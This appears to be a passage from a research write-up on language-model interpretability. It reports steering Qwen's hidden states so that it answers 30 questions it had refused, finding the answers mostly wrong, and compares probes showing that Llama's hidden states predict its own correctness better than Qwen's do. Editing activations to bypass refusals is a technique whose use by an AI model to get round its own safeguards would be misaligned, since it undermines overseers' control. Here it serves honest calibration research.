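Kazei also changed Qwen's hidden states to make it answer 30 questions it had refused. Qwen then answered 77% of them wrong and almost none right, so it had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly. But all 30 were about events after the training cutoff, so it probably could have answered few of them anyway. Refusals of questions about obscure older facts would be a better test, but Qwen hadn't refused any.

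Llama was an exception on two existing sets of trivia questions. On one, PopQA, hidden states predicted whether its answers were correct 24.9 points better than the question alone did, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the gain was only 5.8 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, more than Llama's 3 billion. When Kazei moved Llama's probe between question sets without refitting it, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome.

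Training may explain why Llama differs from Qwen and Gemma. Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had previously answered confidently but wrongly, and the reports on Qwen and Gemma describe nothing similar. To test this explanation, researchers could give two copies of the same model different refusal training and compare their probes.
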